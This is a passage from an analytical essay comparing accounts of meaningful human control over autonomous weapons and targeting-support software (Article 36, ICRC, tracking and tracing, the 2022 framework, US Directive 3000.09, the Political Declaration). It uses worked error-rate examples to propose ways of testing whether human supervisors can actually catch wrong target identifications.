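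These limits would stop autonomous weapons from making some of the identifications that people find hardest to check, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. The ICRC goes further by insisting that people determine whether an attack is lawful. This comes close to requiring a supervisor who can detect a wrong identification, because nobody can determine that a truck is a lawful target if they would have approved a similar civilian truck just as readily. However, the ICRC sets no standard for how often the person must be right.

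Its proposed ban also depends on the quality of the human check. A state barred from building a weapon that finds and attacks suspected fighters by itself could still use the same software to list the same people, give a supervisor 20 seconds for each name, and argue that a person chose every target. If the supervisor could not tell a wrong name from a right one, the ban would change very little for the people on the list.

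### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most influential philosophical account. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper starts with the system rather than the supervisor, and turns this theory into two conditions for the system to meet. The system may include people and institutions as well as machines.

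Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking is the strictest of these conditions about errors. A commander has a reason to spare schools. If a targeting process would strike a building whether it is a barracks or a school, the process does not respond to that reason, and the condition fails even if everyone involved was careful and well trained. The strike in Minab looks like such a failure, because the old database entry kept a change in the building's use from affecting the outcome.

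But tracking applies to the whole system, so the supervisor does not have to notice the problem personally. Software that compared each entry with recent satellite images and withheld doubtful entries could satisfy the condition even if the supervisor added nothing. A supervisor who approves everything cannot help the system meet it.

Tracing requires only an informed and responsible person. A trained officer who knows that a program is wrong one time in ten, and who accepts the blame, could meet this requirement without being able to identify any of the errors. It may have been met in Minab, because if officials did ignore warnings about outdated intelligence, some people were in a position to understand what might happen. A process can therefore have someone to blame for a mistake without having any way to prevent it.

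### The five elements of the 2022 framework

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* tries to turn the debate into something commanders can apply. Its framework, published in 2022, has five elements:

- *Awareness* is knowledge of the weapon and of the situation in which it will operate.
- *Weaponeering* is the choice of a suitable weapon and settings for the target.
- *Context control* is control over the conditions of use, such as where and for how long the weapon operates.
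- *Predictability* is the ability to foresee the effects.
- *Accountability* means that someone answers for them.

The elements build on one another. Awareness informs weaponeering and context control. Awareness and context control make prediction possible, and further processes lead to accountability. A commander who knows that a program misidentifies buses as rocket launchers can keep it away from bus routes and then better predict how many mistakes it will make.

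According to the framework, awareness can fail in three ways. A person may not understand the system, may not know enough about the surroundings, or may trust the machine too much (automation bias). The framework attributes this excessive trust to overestimating the machine's accuracy or not knowing it. This was part of the problem in the robot experiments, where participants rated an adviser whose advice was random above themselves.

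But correcting the overestimate does not enable anyone to find the errors. In the worked example, a program makes 900 correct proposals and 100 wrong ones. A supervisor who knows these figures exactly but sees only a blur can decide how readily to approve, but cannot raise d′ above zero. If that supervisor approves everything, all 100 errors go through, as predicted. The framework's awareness and predictability elements would then be satisfied, at least for identification. To improve the result, the commander would have to use the other elements, for example by restricting the program to places where it makes fewer errors.

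### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The United States has avoided the word "meaningful". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The use of "judgment" instead of "control" matters when, for example, a commander sends a missile to search an area for enemy radars and cannot recall it. The commander has judged that the launch is right but does not control which radar the missile hits.

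American officials say the appropriate level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew facing a ballistic missile cannot examine it for ten minutes. But this flexibility also means that the directive sets no minimum for how well a supervisor must be able to detect errors. It does require realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces that they can readily understand, which could help a supervisor. However, it applies to weapons and does not cover a program that only recommends targets.

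In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. By late September the Pentagon had not released it, according to IANS. Debate over the update has largely concerned definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of writing new ones from scratch. A new definition would affect supervisors mainly if it extended the directive to decision-support systems.

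The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative of 2023, applies more widely, to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. One clause calls on states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, make judgements suited to the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This clause applies more directly to a supervisor than the directive does.

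Its remedy is training, which experiments suggest has limits. The soldiers in Dyer and O'Kane's study became much better at identifying the vehicles they had practised on, but hardly improved on the others. No training could have helped the viewers of a distant image see details the camera had not recorded. A state could also reduce automation bias by making supervisors more suspicious, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

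### The F-16 pilot

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military practice, objects that ordinary air strikes would fail a strict test of control. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes an F-16 pilot on a planned mission. Others have chosen the target, assessed its legality and calculated where the bomb should land. The pilot flies to the release point and drops a guided bomb, relying on the aircraft's systems and perhaps never seeing the target. If control requires whoever releases the weapon to check personally what it will hit, this pilot lacks control, yet few people would call the strike uncontrolled.

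Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the targeting process, and the chapter on targeting in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) takes the same approach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also allows designers and commanders to exercise control. There is good reason to look beyond the last approval. In Wolf's example of a strict and a loose rule for listing people as targets, the choice of rule made more difference than a supervisor who caught 70 per cent of the errors.

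The F-16 case shows that the last person in the process need not be able to catch an error, provided someone else can. In a well-run mission, one analyst has examined the pictures and another has tested the sources. If software replaces the first analyst, the pilot relies on the information sent to the cockpit as before, but the process has lost the person who might have noticed an error.

Adding review stages does not necessarily replace that person, since several reviewers may rely on the same false report. Anyone who claims that control is distributed should therefore be able to say which stage would catch an outdated database entry, a lookalike vehicle, or a phone that now has a different user.

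### Limits set in advance

A commander can also exercise control before an operation by limiting where a system works, for how long, and what it can target. Article 36 accepts that a smaller area and a shorter time make the effects more predictable and so increase control. Turkey wants the Geneva text to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised in advance. Such limits are well justified where supervision is weak, because they still work when the supervisor is tired or the data link fails.

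Suppose 160 of the program's 1,000 proposals come from towns, and 60 of those 160 are wrong. If the commander switches the program off in towns, 800 correct proposals and 40 wrong ones remain.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets lost | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no check | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| No use in towns, no check | 40 | 100 | 4.8% |
| No limit, one supervisor | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |
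| No use in towns, one supervisor | 12 | 180 | 1.6% |

In this invented case, the limit helps almost as much as the supervisor, and the two work well together. But a limit can only exclude a type of place or target that the commander knows to be risky. It cannot distinguish a farm trailer from a rocket launcher in a field where the program is allowed to work. It also depends on conditions staying the same, and a fixed perimeter around an empty barracks does not help displaced families who move in overnight. Because conditions can change, Article 36 wants people to be able to intervene in longer operations.

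A cap on the number of engagements reduces wrong strikes only by reducing the total number of strikes, unless someone picks out the best-supported proposals.

### Control as an illusion

A more radical criticism is that human control can be an illusion that makes people feel safer than they are. Kahn's warning about a false sense of security applies to a supervisor who has the formal power to refuse but lacks the evidence to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the supervisor similarly absorbs the blame for failures that arose elsewhere in the system.

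This criticism applies most strongly to accounts that emphasise responsibility. If control requires only that an informed person answers for the strike, an army can meet the requirement by training supervisors and recording their names. The stronger parts of Article 36's account partly avoid this problem, because a supervisor without accurate information about the target fails its test even if they are willing to take the blame.

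The criticism is partly a factual claim, and it will be true of only some checks. Operators looking at radar images distinguished missile launchers from cargo carriers very well, so a refusal from them would have been evidence against the machine's identification. Students who compared drone stills with face photographs did little better than chance. An army can test its own supervisors to find out which group they resemble.

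Human supervision is harder to justify when the supervisor catches errors but the machine is already very accurate. In the example with only 10 wrong proposals in 1,000, the supervisor refused about 14 valid targets for every wrong one caught. People who want human control mainly to prevent mistakes have to decide whether catching those errors justifies the refusals. Those who believe a moral agent should decide about life and death may keep the supervisor regardless, but then they cannot defend the arrangement on grounds of accuracy.

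### From definitions to tests

None of these accounts specifies a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a minimum d′. The table suggests what an army would have to measure before claiming that a human check satisfied each account. The middle column concerns a supervisor who is informed and responsible but cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones.

| Account | Could that supervisor satisfy it? | What to measure |
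|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably not, but it sets no threshold | Refusals of planted right and wrong proposals, and whether a refusal stops the attack in time |
| ICRC | Probably not | The same, with targets that are correctly labelled but unlawful to attack |
| Tracking | Only if the rest of the system catches the errors | How often the final decision changes when a relevant fact changes |
| Tracing | Yes | Whether a named person knows the system's error rate and limits before using it |
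| 2022 framework | Yes, if the effects are predictable | Predicted errors compared with those found in a later audit |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the Pentagon considers it appropriate | Nothing specific until someone sets a level for each use |
| Political Declaration | Yes, after training | Accuracy with and without the machine's advice, before and after training |

Testers could measure tracking with matched pairs. Each pair would show the same place, once with a lawful target and once with a relevant fact changed, such as a farm trailer in place of a launcher or a newer report that a school has moved into a barracks. The supervisor would see the two versions on different days. The process would pass a pair only if the attack went ahead in the lawful version and not in the other.

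The first supervisor from the worked example approves 90 per cent of correct proposals and refuses 70 per cent of wrong ones. If the two decisions are independent, that supervisor passes 63 pairs out of 100. Someone who approves half of all proposals at random passes about 25, and someone who approves everything passes none, despite getting every lawful version right. Pairs with a false report in the file would also expose common-source errors.

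The ICRC's condition needs its own test cases because a target can be correctly identified and still be unlawful to attack. A test might include a real army truck marked as an ambulance, or a headquarters that its unit has left. Supervisors who score well on identifying vehicle types could still approve attacks on both.

For Article 36, testers would also have to time the whole sequence. If a supervisor needs four minutes to notice an error but the missile leaves after two, noticing the error helps only if someone can still divert the missile. The test should therefore run at the pace of a real operation and count a refusal only if it arrives in time.

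Strict standards require large tests. A supervisor would have to refuse 59 planted wrong proposals in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent get through. A supervisor who refused every proposal would also pass, so the standard has to limit refusals of correct proposals as well. The right limits depend on how much worse it is to kill the wrong person than to miss a target. Experiments cannot settle that judgement, and the Geneva text leaves it to each state.
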